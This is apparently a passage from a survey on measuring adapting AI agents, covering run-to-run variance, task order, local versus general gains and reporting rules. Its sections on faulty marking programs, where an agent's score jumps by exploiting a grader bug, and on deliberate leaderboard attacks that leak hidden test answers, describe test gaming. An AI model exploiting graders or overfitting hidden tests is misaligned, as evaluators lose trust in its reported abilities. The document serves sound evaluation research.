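| WebArena | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 / 49.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 / 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 / 52.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 / 56.4 |
| SCUBA | 29.7 | 28.0 | – | 31.1 | – |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). If memory had no effect, about 23% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large. After three more runs of each system, the gain was 1.4 points and p was 0.07. The gain may well be real, but six runs were not enough to establish it.

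With the tasks shuffled, ReasoningBank scored an average of 4.5 points below the agent without memory. That agent starts afresh on every task, so its expected score is the same in any order. But on VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank did slightly better with shuffled tasks. On WebArena, in one of the shuffled orders, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower with ReasoningBank than without memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only about one point lower.

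Memory also tended to make the runs differ more. The three benchmarks have 12 groups of tasks, so the two methods give 24 comparisons with the baseline. The standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of them, and by more than half in 11. But three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and each baseline is used in two comparisons. In one group, the three baseline runs happened to be almost identical, so the standard deviation for both methods was at least five times as large. The evidence that memory adds variance was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

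### Lessons that did not apply

Ye and colleagues read some of the agents' memories to find out what had gone wrong. Many lessons were sensible in general but useless in a browser. The agents recommended programming interfaces that they couldn't use, and advised asking the user for confirmation when there was no user to ask. An agent that asked for confirmation could wait until its time ran out.

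Unclear tasks and faulty marking also produced bad lessons. The instruction in one task was to "show me something" for a person who grinds their teeth, and the correct response was to find a mouth guard in the shop. The agent gave medical advice instead, failed, and stored a lesson about collecting details from patients. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent $0.00, but the marking program rejected the answer because it didn't match "0". The agent concluded that it should check whether the customer had other accounts.

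An agent can also learn a bad method and reuse it on later tasks. When the map site failed to load, one agent estimated the distance from coordinates with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a globe. The estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent stored the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the method later.

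Ye and colleagues tried three repairs, which changed only how the agent wrote its memories. They gave it the marking criteria after each task, told it which clicks had failed, and instructed it not to recommend actions that were impossible in the browser. Together, the repairs raised ReasoningBank's score by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss. Based on the published averages, the share is about 44% if the loss is measured from the score of the agent without memory, and about a third if it is measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. In both shuffled orders, the repaired agent still did worse than the agent without memory.

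### The hidden easy-to-hard order

The default order follows the tasks' identification numbers, and the people who wrote these benchmarks seem to have started with easy tasks. In two of the three sequences the team plotted, the agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of the early tasks and fewer than 40% of the later ones. An agent that begins with easy tasks can fill its memory with lessons from successes before it reaches the hard ones.

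This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Shuffling also separates similar tasks that the default order placed together, which can affect scores by itself. *LifeMem* (2026) describes a memory method that scored 44.1 with GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks were grouped and 39.6 when tasks came in random order. Collecting five experiences of the same kind before updating the memory recovered a little under half of the loss. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could keep similar tasks together and present the groups from hardest to easiest.

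Task order also affects what the agent has learned by the end. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) reports an experiment that shuffled only the practice tasks, then tested each final memory on the same programming problems. The scores still varied with the order, but varied less when a controller could reject proposed changes to the memory. Most studies nevertheless use a single order because, as *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) points out, each new order means repeating the whole sequence, including every update and every intermediate test.

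### Why the run is the unit of analysis

A system's score can vary between runs even when it learns nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, harness and sampling setting, all without memory, ten times each on 500 coding tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the sampling temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic.

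Without memory, however, luck on one task doesn't affect the next, so much of it cancels out. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the chance that three attempts don't all have the same result is 3p(1 − p). On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the agent without memory had mixed results on 18.3% of tasks. The average of p(1 − p) is therefore about 0.061, and the standard deviation between runs should be

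√(0.061 / 180) ≈ 1.8 points

The measured spread was 2.4 points. ReasoningBank's was 4.1, though three runs are too few to show that its spread is really larger.

When a system keeps memory between tasks, one chance event early in a run can affect dozens of later tasks. Three runs of 180 tasks each therefore provide three independent outcomes of the learning process, not 540. An evaluator who treats every task as independent will usually report an error margin that is too small. Adding tasks to each run reduces the effect of luck on individual tasks, but the evaluator needs more runs to measure how much the learning varies.

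### How many runs a small gain needs

The GitLab tasks also show how expensive small gains are to confirm. The published standard deviations are 3.34 points for ReasoningBank and 1.98 for the agent without memory. These figures divide by the number of runs. Estimating the spread of future runs requires dividing by one less than that, which raises them to 4.09 and 2.42. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

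√((4.09² + 2.42²) / 3) ≈ 2.7 points

The uncorrected figures would give 2.2. Suppose the evaluator wants to confirm a gain of 1.5 points on these tasks, which is the gain ReasoningBank had on WebArena as a whole. For 1.5 points to equal two standard errors, each system needs

(4.09² + 2.42²) / 0.75² ≈ 40 runs

or 27 with the uncorrected figures. Even then, about half of such experiments would miss the gain, because a measured difference falls below the true one about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 79 runs of each system. At roughly $25 for a full WebArena run with GPT-5-mini, 79 runs of each would cost about $4,000.

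Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. After six runs, ReasoningBank was 4.6 points ahead on GitLab and 5.9 points behind on tasks that involve several sites. Each difference is more than three times its standard error. The overall gain of 1.4 points therefore averages over a probable improvement on one row of the profile and a probable loss on another.

### Cheaper designs

Testing each saved state several times can reduce the number of learning runs. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, ran seven methods for improving prompts, memories or harnesses, with 1,030 learning runs in all. They tested each result repeatedly on a frozen copy and separated two sources of variation. Test noise, σ, is the standard deviation when the same saved state takes the test again. Run-to-run variation, τ, is the standard deviation of true quality between states from different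 learning runs. To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²/M) / Δ²

learning runs, where M is the number of times each final state takes the test. Repeated testing shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table gives N for a difference of 3.4 points, the median lead that new methods had over their strongest competitor in nine papers.

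| Benchmark | Each state tested once | Each state tested many times |
|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 |
| OfficeQA (questions about documents) | 10 | 5 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 23 | 3 |

Repeated testing helps most on Terminal-Bench, where most of the variation is test noise. The "1" for SpreadsheetBench applies only if the evaluator already knows how much runs vary, which takes several runs to find out. Detecting a difference of only 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench with one test per state raises the number to 181.

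**Paired orders.** An evaluator who compares two learning methods can give both the same shuffled order, then use a new order for the next pair of runs. If an order is hard for both methods, much of its effect disappears from the difference between them:

variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores, and ρ is the correlation between their scores in the same order. If both standard deviations are 4 points and ρ is 0.5, the variance falls from 32 to 16, so half as many runs are enough. If ρ is near zero, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, but the runs still cover many orders instead of one. Pairing by order doesn't help when comparing a method with an agent that has no memory, because that agent's expected score doesn't depend on the order. One set of that agent's runs can serve as the baseline for every method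 and order.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested frozen copies of trading agents on the same market episodes, with and without access to what the agents had learned, and compared them with an agent that never learned. This control needs no extra learning runs. An agent with its memory switched off should perform like the one that never learned, so a clear difference between the two suggests noise or a fault in the setup.

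The same study addresses a bias in measures of forgetting. Many formulas, including the one Chen and colleagues used for their four kinds of drift, count a fall in score as forgetting and a rise as zero, so chance alone produces some apparent forgetting. If the difference between two tests of an unchanged system has a standard deviation of 4 points, its average "forgetting" is about 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. To correct for this, Lin and colleagues subtract the apparent forgetting of the agent that never learned.

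### When a lucky score guides the learning

Noise can also affect the learning itself, because methods that keep whichever version scores best on validation tasks partly select for luck. If ten versions are equally good and test noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest score will be about 6 points above their true level on average.

Zeng and colleagues found this effect in two methods on Terminal-Bench. By the methods' own scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the team tested every version eight more times on the same tasks, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Among 100 proposed sets of instructions, the best were better than chance alone would explain. But when the team used one attempt at the tasks to pick the better of two sets, it chose correctly only 49.7% of the time.

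Repeating the test averages out luck in individual attempts, but not in the choice of tasks. A version may happen to suit these 18 validation tasks unusually well and so score well in every repeat, which only testing on new tasks can reveal.

Even fresh tasks don't help if the marking program has a fault, because the agent can exploit the same fault on every task. In the version of SpreadsheetBench released with one method, the marking program treated every formula as an empty cell. Adding one sentence telling GPT-5.6 Luna to write values instead of formulas raised its score from 35.3% to 75.2%. The best learning method gained 38.4 points with the faulty program and 5.9 with a repaired one. Across the benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues repaired such faults, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

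### How a hidden test leaks

A developer can fit a system to a test without seeing the questions, as long as the test returns scores, because the scores reveal some of the answers. Suppose a developer submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions. About half of the sets will score above 50% by luck. If the developer combines those sets by majority vote, the combined answers will score about 71% on this test but 50% on new questions.

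Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence called the reusable holdout in 2015. The developer has an open training set, and the evaluator keeps a hidden test set. Whenever the developer asks how well a system does, a program computes the score on both sets. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which the developer could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added and counts this answer towards a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the evaluator needs new test data. The method works best with thousands of test items. With 60 held-out tasks, a single task moves the score by 1.7 points, so the noise needed to hide individual results would also hide most gains.

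In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a simpler rule for public rankings, the Ladder. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin (Allouah and Duchi, 2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*). Most random submissions therefore reveal no new information, which removes most of what the attack above relies on. Developers may already follow a similar rule on ordinary leaderboards by responding mostly to clear improvements over the best result so far. This could explain why a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions found little evidence of severe overfitting.

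A capability profile weakens this protection because systems can lead in many ways. A system that is mediocre overall may lead in coding, or in a weighted mixture of coding and planning, and each new lead reveals something about the hidden tasks. Allouah and Duchi worked out how large a test set must be to stay reliable after k submissions, each of which may depend on earlier feedback. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows in proportion to log k. If the number of criteria is at least a certain multiple of log k, the required size grows in proportion to √k. In the second case, going from 10,000 submissions to a million would require a test set ten times as large, rather than one and a half times.

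They also attacked four existing benchmarks. Each submission randomly assigned every question to one of two language models, and a final submission combined the assignments that had scored well. The table shows how often this final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Attacker sees only new best averages | Attacker sees profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
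| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 61.2% | 100.0% |

In the right-hand column, the attacker saw a submission's profile only if no earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on one. The attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes the same problem. The risk is probably higher when software proposes and tests the changes, because it can make thousands of submissions with little effort. An evaluator can limit the leak by returning only a coarse overall score during development and keeping the profile on the final tasks private until the end.

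### Minimum reporting rules

In the nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, none of the 171 main comparisons came with an error margin, and only six averaged more than one learning run. A report on an adapting system should include at least the following:

- **Runs:** the number of complete learning runs, the score of each one, and the standard deviation with its formula. The version without learning needs repeated runs too.
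- **Uncertainty:** an error margin for the gain itself, calculated with the run as the unit. If the result is null, the report should also state the smallest gain that the experiment could reliably have detected.
- **Order:** how the evaluator chose the task order, and separate results for the default order and at least two shuffled ones. Two are enough to reveal a large problem, but not to estimate how much order matters in general.
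- **Repeated tests:** how often each saved state took the test, with test noise and run-to-run variation reported separately where possible.
- **Feedback:** which scores the system and its developers saw, in how much detail, and how many versions they tried.
- **Final test:** a score on tasks that played no part in choosing the version, and a statement of how often anyone had used those tasks before.
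- **Marking:** any changes to the official marking program, and a check by hand of some answers behind the largest gains.

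## When practice on the tested tasks makes a profile look more even than it is

A gain can hold up over many runs and shuffled orders and still appear only on the tasks the system practised. Such gains are often largest in the domains where a system starts out weak, so they can raise the low scores in a capability profile and make an uneven system look well-rounded.

### General gain plus local gain

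To separate the two kinds of gain, an evaluator needs a set of practised tasks and a set of held-out, or fresh, tasks for each domain, both calling for the same ability. If P is the system's score on the practised tasks and F its score on the fresh ones, then

general gain = F after practice − F before practice

local gain = (P after practice − P before practice) − general gain

The measured change on the practised tasks is the sum of the two. Each set needs its own starting score because the two sets are rarely equally hard.

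Local gain is often largest where scores start low because there is more room for it. Suppose a system gets no better at anything but memorises the answers to a share c of the tasks it used to fail. A domain with a starting score of s then rises to

s + c × (100 − s)

and two domains that were d points apart end up only (1 − c) × d points apart. If the system memorises four-fifths of the answers it was missing, a gap of 60 points shrinks to 12. Developers and users tend to add to the effect, since they practise most where a system fails most.

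Chance alone can make weak domains appear to gain more. A very low score on a small test is partly bad luck, so the next score will probably be higher even without practice. With 40 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, the standard deviation of a score is about 8 percentage points. An evaluator testing for this pattern should therefore use one test to decide which domains are weak and another to measure their starting scores.

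### An invented example with five domains

The agent in this example has practised in five domains. Before practice, it scored the same on both sets of tasks.

| Domain | Before practice | Practised tasks, after | Fresh tasks, after | General gain | Local gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 92 | 90 | 0 | 2 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 88 | 81 | 1 | 7 |
| Reading long documents | 70 | 86 | 71 | 1 | 15 |
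| Data analysis | 50 | 84 | 53 | 3 | 31 |
| Scheduling | 30 | 80 | 34 | 4 | 46 |
| **Average** | **64** | **86** | **65.8** | **1.8** | **20.2** |
| **Highest minus lowest** | **60** | **12** | **56** | | |

On the practised tasks, the gap between the best and worst domains falls from 60 points to 12. On fresh tasks it is still 56 points. Someone who saw only the scores on practised tasks might reasonably trust the agent with scheduling, but it would fail about two out of three new scheduling tasks.

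The range uses only two of the five scores, but the standard deviation, which uses all five, leads to the same conclusion. It falls from 21.5 to 4.0 on the practised tasks and to 20.1 on the fresh ones. The agent became slightly better and slightly more even, but more than nine-tenths of its average gain is limited to the practised tasks.

### Evidence for parts of the effect

No published study seems to have measured the whole effect. To do so, researchers would need to have one adapting system practise in several domains, and test it in each domain before and after on both practised and fresh tasks. Researchers have measured parts of the effect, mostly while studying something else.

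*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a related illusion called "capability contortions". Hendrycks and colleagues rated models on ten abilities taken from research on human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A long context window can hide that weakness, because the model can keep a whole codebase in its context instead of remembering it. Web search can similarly make up for unreliable recall.

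A contortion is the use of one ability in place of another. It doesn't require practice on the test, and it can work on fresh tasks too. But an adapting system can produce a local gain this way. If an agent finds an old timetable in its notes and changes the dates, it is using retrieval in place of planning. This works only while new timetables resemble old ones.

The most local gains come from memorising answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes small models, with up to 344 million parameters, whose training text contained copies of a mathematics test. The models scored higher because they had superficially memorised the test, not because they had learned to solve such problems.

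Practice can also be limited to one type of question, which is harder to detect. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same related material, such as about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. Both leads shrank to about half a point, which was not statistically significant.

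The older models gained much more from this preparation than the newer ones, and some had started at the level of random guessing. This fits the idea that gains are largest where earlier preparation was poorest, although the comparison is between models, not between domains within one model.

Evaluators usually score ARC Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had no significant lead over older ones in that format, but had a large lead when the same questions were presented as multiple choice, with all the options listed. The newer models had apparently improved more at answering multiple-choice questions than at science or common sense.

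Testing with new questions alone would not have revealed this, because a model that has learned a format also does better on new questions in that format. The improvement is evidence of a general gain in science only if it also appears when the format changes.

### Practised and fresh tasks compared in several domains

Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* They tested six ways of giving an agent a "skill", meaning instructions or code that it loads before each task. Five are existing methods that revise the skill after practice, and in the sixth the model writes it once. All six used the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and a separate skill for each kind of work.

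Six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results. In 21 of them, the skill raised the score on the practised tasks. Five of those 21 skills kept the whole gain on fresh tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none.

The published scores also show whether local gain was largest where scores started low. The table averages results across the six methods. It combines the two biomedical benchmarks because they used the same practice tasks.

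| Kind of work | Starting score, practised tasks | Gain on practised tasks | Gain on fresh tasks | Local gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 27.8 | +7.2 | +6.7 | 0.5 |
| Software repair | 30.0 | +7.5 | +3.3 | 4.2 |
| Spreadsheets | 42.5 | +13.8 | +4.6 | 9.2 |
| Biomedical programming | 42.5 | −4.6 | −2.9 | −1.7 |
| Scientific visualisation | 60.7 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The results only partly fit this pattern. Visualisation scores started highest and hardly changed, as expected. But health scores started lowest and showed almost no local gain, even though the fresh questions came from different medical specialties. Spreadsheet scores started in the middle, and two-thirds of their gain disappeared on fresh tasks. A low starting score leaves room for local gain, but it doesn't determine how much memorised details will raise the score.

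A low starting score does not guarantee a large general gain either. In *GDPevo*, agents learned from five solved business tasks and then attempted five new ones that combined the same company rules differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest starting score of the four models, 43.6%, and gained 5.2 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, 50.6%, and gained 16.4. The model that started lowest may also have been the worst at learning from the solved tasks.

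Piao and colleagues read the skills to see why some gains were local. Like the notes that Zhao and colleagues studied, many of them stated a detail of one practice task as a rule for every task. One skill told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. A later edit told it to "always create" one, which raised the practised score by 5 points and lowered the fresh score by 5. An earlier edit that added general checks on output files raised the practised score by only 2.5 points but the fresh score by 10. Choosing between the two edits by practised score would therefore have favoured the one that lowered the fresh score.

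The next table gives the range between the best and worst kinds of work. It includes GSO, the team's own method, which keeps only a guide to writing skills and writes a new skill for each task.

| Method | Range on practised tasks | Range on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 32.9 | 40.8 |
| Skill written once | 27.8 | 37.6 |
| SkillGen | 26.1 | 38.9 |
| Trace2Skill | 28.0 | 39.8 |
| SkillOpt | 52.5 | 34.7 |
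| EvoSkill | 22.9 | 33.7 |
| GEPA | 26.2 | 38.9 |
| GSO | 13.2 | 33.3 |

For six of the seven methods, the range narrowed more on practised tasks than on fresh ones, as expected. SkillOpt is the exception because its score on the practised biomedical tasks fell from 42.5% to 15%, which made its profile look less even. The differences are small for most methods, and a single task in the fresh tests changes a score by between 2.5 and about 5 points. Each row also combines five separately learned skills, so no single agent had learned all five kinds of work.

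GSO has the biggest contrast, but local gain is not the cause, since GSO improved every kind of work on fresh tasks. Its average gain was 8.6 points on practised tasks and 20.9 on fresh ones, so the practised scores understated its improvement as well as making it look more even than it was. An evaluator therefore has to check evenness and improvement separately.

More varied practice may not be enough to remove the remaining holes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studied an artificial task in which networks with identical training data still differed in whether they could use what they had learned and whether they kept it after later training, so gaps in the data were only part of the explanation.

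### Retests and brain training in people

People make local gains too. A 2007 meta-analysis by John Hausknecht and colleagues found that people who retake a test of mental ability score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on average, or about four IQ points. The gain was larger when the second test was identical to the first. In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues reported that 11,430 people who used brain-training exercises for six weeks improved on every exercise but showed no convincing improvement on other tests, even ones that relied on similar abilities. Later research has found some transfer to similar tasks and little to distant ones. An AI system has even more opportunity for local gains because it can store every question and answer word for word.

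### When users bring the practised tasks

A local gain is still useful if the practised tasks are the ones people need done. Many offices produce the same report every month, and an assistant that has learned that report is worth having even if it couldn't write a different one. If a share w of the tasks in actual use are practised tasks or close copies of them, the expected score is

w × P + (1 − w) × F

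For the agent in the five-domain example, this gives a scheduling score of 75 if nine-tenths of the work is familiar and 39 if only one-tenth is. With the same w in every domain, the range in use is

12w + 56(1 − w)

which is about 16 points for the first office and 52 for the second. The practised profile is a fairly good description of the agent's performance in the first office, and the fresh profile is much better for the second.

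An evaluator can estimate w from records of past work, but w may differ between domains and can drop suddenly when the work changes. A failure on an unfamiliar task may also have worse consequences than one on a routine task. An average success rate does not reflect either risk.

### Cheap repairs as a general ability

A stronger objection is that a profile measures the wrong thing. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at particular tasks is not intelligence. In the definition that ARC Prize quotes, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

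On this view, a low score before practice matters little if the system can raise it with a few examples. A system that could close any gap this way would have a valuable general ability, even if its profile was jagged when tested.

Some repairs already take little money or data. In *GDPevo*, GPT-5.5 gained 15 points on the unseen tasks. Writing the skill for one group of tasks cost about $1.36, based on the published figures, not counting the work of preparing the five correct answers that the agent learned from. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* built a memory from only 16 failures. Even a narrow repair can take skill to find, as with the overpowered card that Epoch AI banned from its board-game test.

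Under Chollet's definition, however, not every gain earns credit. ARC Prize warns that developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data, which hides how well it generalises. The 46-point local gain in scheduling would earn more credit after five practice tasks than after 5,000. If the test repeats the practice tasks, even a quick gain earns little credit, because generalising to them is easy.

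Even when a gap is easy to repair, the repair comes only after the first failure, and someone has to notice the gap and provide suitable tasks and feedback. This doesn't help with a job that comes up only once, or one where the first mistake does serious harm. Repairs can also interfere with one another. For example, fixing scheduling might make the agent worse at data analysis.

### Equal preparation before a comparison

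If systems have had different amounts of practice, giving them all the same preparation may be fairer than testing them as they are. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They trained each model on material for one benchmark, tested it on that benchmark, and started again from the original model for the next one.

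Without this preparation, benchmarks often ranked the models differently. Agreement between two rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, averaged 0.52. This is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.52 means agreement on 76% of pairs. After equal preparation, τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of pairs.

The share of score variation that a single underlying factor could explain also rose, from 70% to 86%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent difference between models' strengths comes from differences in preparation. They recommend the method for estimating a model's potential, for instance when choosing one to adapt, and direct testing for measuring how well a model works now.

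Prepared models could still have uneven profiles despite their result. If every model scored about 90 in coding and 30 in scheduling, with small differences due to overall strength, one factor could explain all the variation between models even though every profile was uneven. The team also trained a separate copy for each benchmark, so no copy had to keep all 24 skills at once.

Equal preparation can also correct scores that are too low. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a mathematics model with versions that developers had trained further for reasoning. These versions led by an average of 27 points. The lead almost disappeared after Wang and Heckel prepared all the models on the test questions, using one correct answer and rewarding each model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers.

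This preparation used the same questions as the scoring, so the gain might have been limited to those questions. To check, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of one test and scored them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models had not just learned particular questions. At least some of the original low score must have come from unfamiliarity with the task rather than a lack of mathematical ability. However, some models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept their lead, so preparation did not explain every difference.

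Requiring equal preparation could also give developers less reason to train for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, such a rule has a single stable outcome, in which models rank by their underlying quality. In the same analysis, ordinary leaderboards have no stable outcome, so some developer can always do better by changing its strategy. Equal preparation is harder to arrange when companies don't let outsiders train their models. If the systems adapt while in use, the evaluator can often get around this by giving them all the same practice tasks and letting each learn in its usual way.

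### Four checks that separate the views

Even scores on practised tasks could come from many narrow fixes or from a system that is good at learning. Four checks help to distinguish these two explanations.

The evaluator can reset the agent's state by restoring its starting notes, instructions or weights, then repeat the practised tasks. If the example agent's scheduling score falls from 80 back to about 30, the gain depended on that state. This drop is expected under both views, so the check mainly rules out other causes, such as an update by the provider or answers left in a workspace.

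In Lin and colleagues' trading experiments, an agent using SkillBoost scored 1.24 lower on the benchmark's scale when its learned skill was switched off. On episodes similar to its practice, an agent using SkillOpt scored 0.76 higher than one that never learned, but switching off its skill made almost no difference, so the gain may have had little to do with the skill.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones when a developer may have trained on a test. For an agent, the evaluator can also change surface details, such as file formats, names and the order of information, while keeping the procedure the same. A copy of the system saved before practice should also attempt the changed tasks, because the changes may make them harder.

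In the same trading experiments, all five methods for revising skills gained on new episodes similar to the practised ones. When the team changed how the agents saw the market or which opponents they faced, all five gained less, and three scored below the agent that never learned. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but all five are in the same direction.

An evaluator can have the agent practise every domain except one, such as scheduling, and see whether that domain improves anyway. It is best to repeat the experiment with a different domain left out each time, since some domains are easier to improve than others.

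In *EvolvingBrain* (2026), agents built skills from six themes in a simulated world of scientific investigations and then attempted 30 tasks from two other themes. Without the skills, agents scored 14.4 points lower on the new themes than on the original six, and with the skills they scored 12.4 points lower. The skills therefore raised the average score by about 2 points more on the new themes, whereas a local gain would have been larger on the original six.

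The result of this check can depend on the kind of feedback agents learn from. When agents in *GDPevo* learned from correct answers, their skills lowered scores in another domain in five of six tests, by up to 5 points. When they learned from the scores of their own attempts, their skills raised scores in three of the six tests and never lowered them by more than 1 point. Each test had only five tasks, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the difference.

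The evaluator gives the system a series of new weaknesses to fix and records how many practice tasks, or how much money, each repair takes to reach a chosen score on fresh tasks. The tasks need to be fresh because the system may memorise practised ones quickly every time. If four successive repairs take 40, 24, 15 and 10 practice tasks, the system may be learning how to learn, whereas 40, 41, 38 and 42 would show that earlier repairs aren't making later ones any easier.

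Later weaknesses may just be easier to repair, so the evaluator should vary the order of repairs and compare the effort each one takes with the effort a fresh copy needs to repair only that weakness. This check is needed even when a system retains what it has learned. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), agents forgot little of their earlier competence but still struggled to use newly introduced skills. Piao and colleagues leave open whether GSO's guide to writing skills, once learned on one kind of work, would help with another. If it did, that would be one way for later repairs to take less effort.

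| Check | Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the state | Practised scores return to the starting level | The gain depends on what the system stored |
| | Practised scores stay high | The gain has another cause, such as a model update or a leak |
| Change surface details | The gain remains | The system has learned more than wording and format |
| | The gain disappears | The gain is mostly local |
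| Leave one domain unpractised | That domain improves too | Some learning carries over, or practice corrected a general bad habit |
| | That domain stays the same | The profile is more even only where the system practised |
| | That domain gets worse | Practice elsewhere does harm |
| Track repair costs | Costs fall from one repair to the next | Earlier repairs make later ones easier |
| | Costs stay low | The system repairs gaps cheaply, but one at a time |
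| | Costs stay high or rise | Every new kind of work needs its own expensive practice |

An agent might lose its gain whenever the surface details change but need only three examples to recover it. Such an agent could suit an office with repetitive work and someone to correct its mistakes. For a one-off scheduling job, the agent's score of 34 on fresh tasks is the relevant one.

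## Reporting a changing profile and deciding when to measure again

Different users need different numbers from the same test, so a report on an adapting system should give several scores for each domain and state how much experience the system had for each score. The report also goes out of date as the system keeps learning, so the evaluator needs a rule for when to test again.

### A filled-in report

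System H is an invented office agent that starts with an empty memory. It works through 200 practice tasks in three blocks and learns after each task whether its work was correct. After each block, the evaluator tests a frozen copy on 60 held-out tasks per domain. The evaluator runs the whole process eight times, with a different task order each time. In this example, the practised and held-out tasks have the same scores at first use.

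| Domain | Practice tasks | First use (%) | Practised tasks, after (%) | Held-out tasks, after (%) | Held-out gain, with 95% interval | Cost of adaptation | Largest loss elsewhere during the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 80 | 40 | 78 | 52 | +12 (+7 to +17) | $96 | Coding, −5 |
| Spreadsheets | 80 | 55 | 74 | 66 | +11 (+6 to +16) | $120 | Scheduling, −3 |
| Customer email | 40 | 70 | 79 | 71 | +1 (−3 to +5) | $30 | Coding, −1 |
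| Coding | 0 | 82 | – | 76 | −6 (−10 to −2) | – | – |
| Long documents | 0 | 65 | – | 66 | +1 (−4 to +6) | – | – |

The "after" scores come from the end of the stream. The cost of adaptation covers model fees for practice and note-writing, and the pay of the person who marked the work. It excludes running costs, which rise from $0.40 to $0.55 per task after practice because the agent now reads its notes.

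The held-out score rose by only 3.8 points on average, but whether to use the practiced copy depends on the domain. Practice clearly helped with scheduling and spreadsheets. The email gain is mostly local and may not be a general improvement. Someone who mainly needs coding would pay more per task for worse work, and would do better with a fresh copy or with the memory switched off.

Above the table, the report should state the tested configuration, the test dates and the source of feedback. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents in the physical world, notes that reports don't always state whether an agent could consult the judge during a run. For System H, the report would state that memory was read-only, the agent never saw its marks and the provider released no update during the tests.

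### Copies that grow apart

The intervals in the table describe the average gain, and a single copy's gain can differ a lot from that average. The scheduling interval, which is based on eight runs, implies a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. A customer's copy could plausibly gain anywhere from 0 to 24 points, although some of that spread is test noise.

Copies in real use probably differ more than these eight, which all did the same tasks. A law office and a shop give their copies different work, and one user may correct every mistake while another accepts whatever the agent produces. People also tend to give an agent more of the work it already does well, so early differences can grow. After a few months, the copies have a range of profiles, and an average can hide how their scores are spread. Half the copies might score 40 in scheduling and the other half 80, with none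 near the mean of 60.

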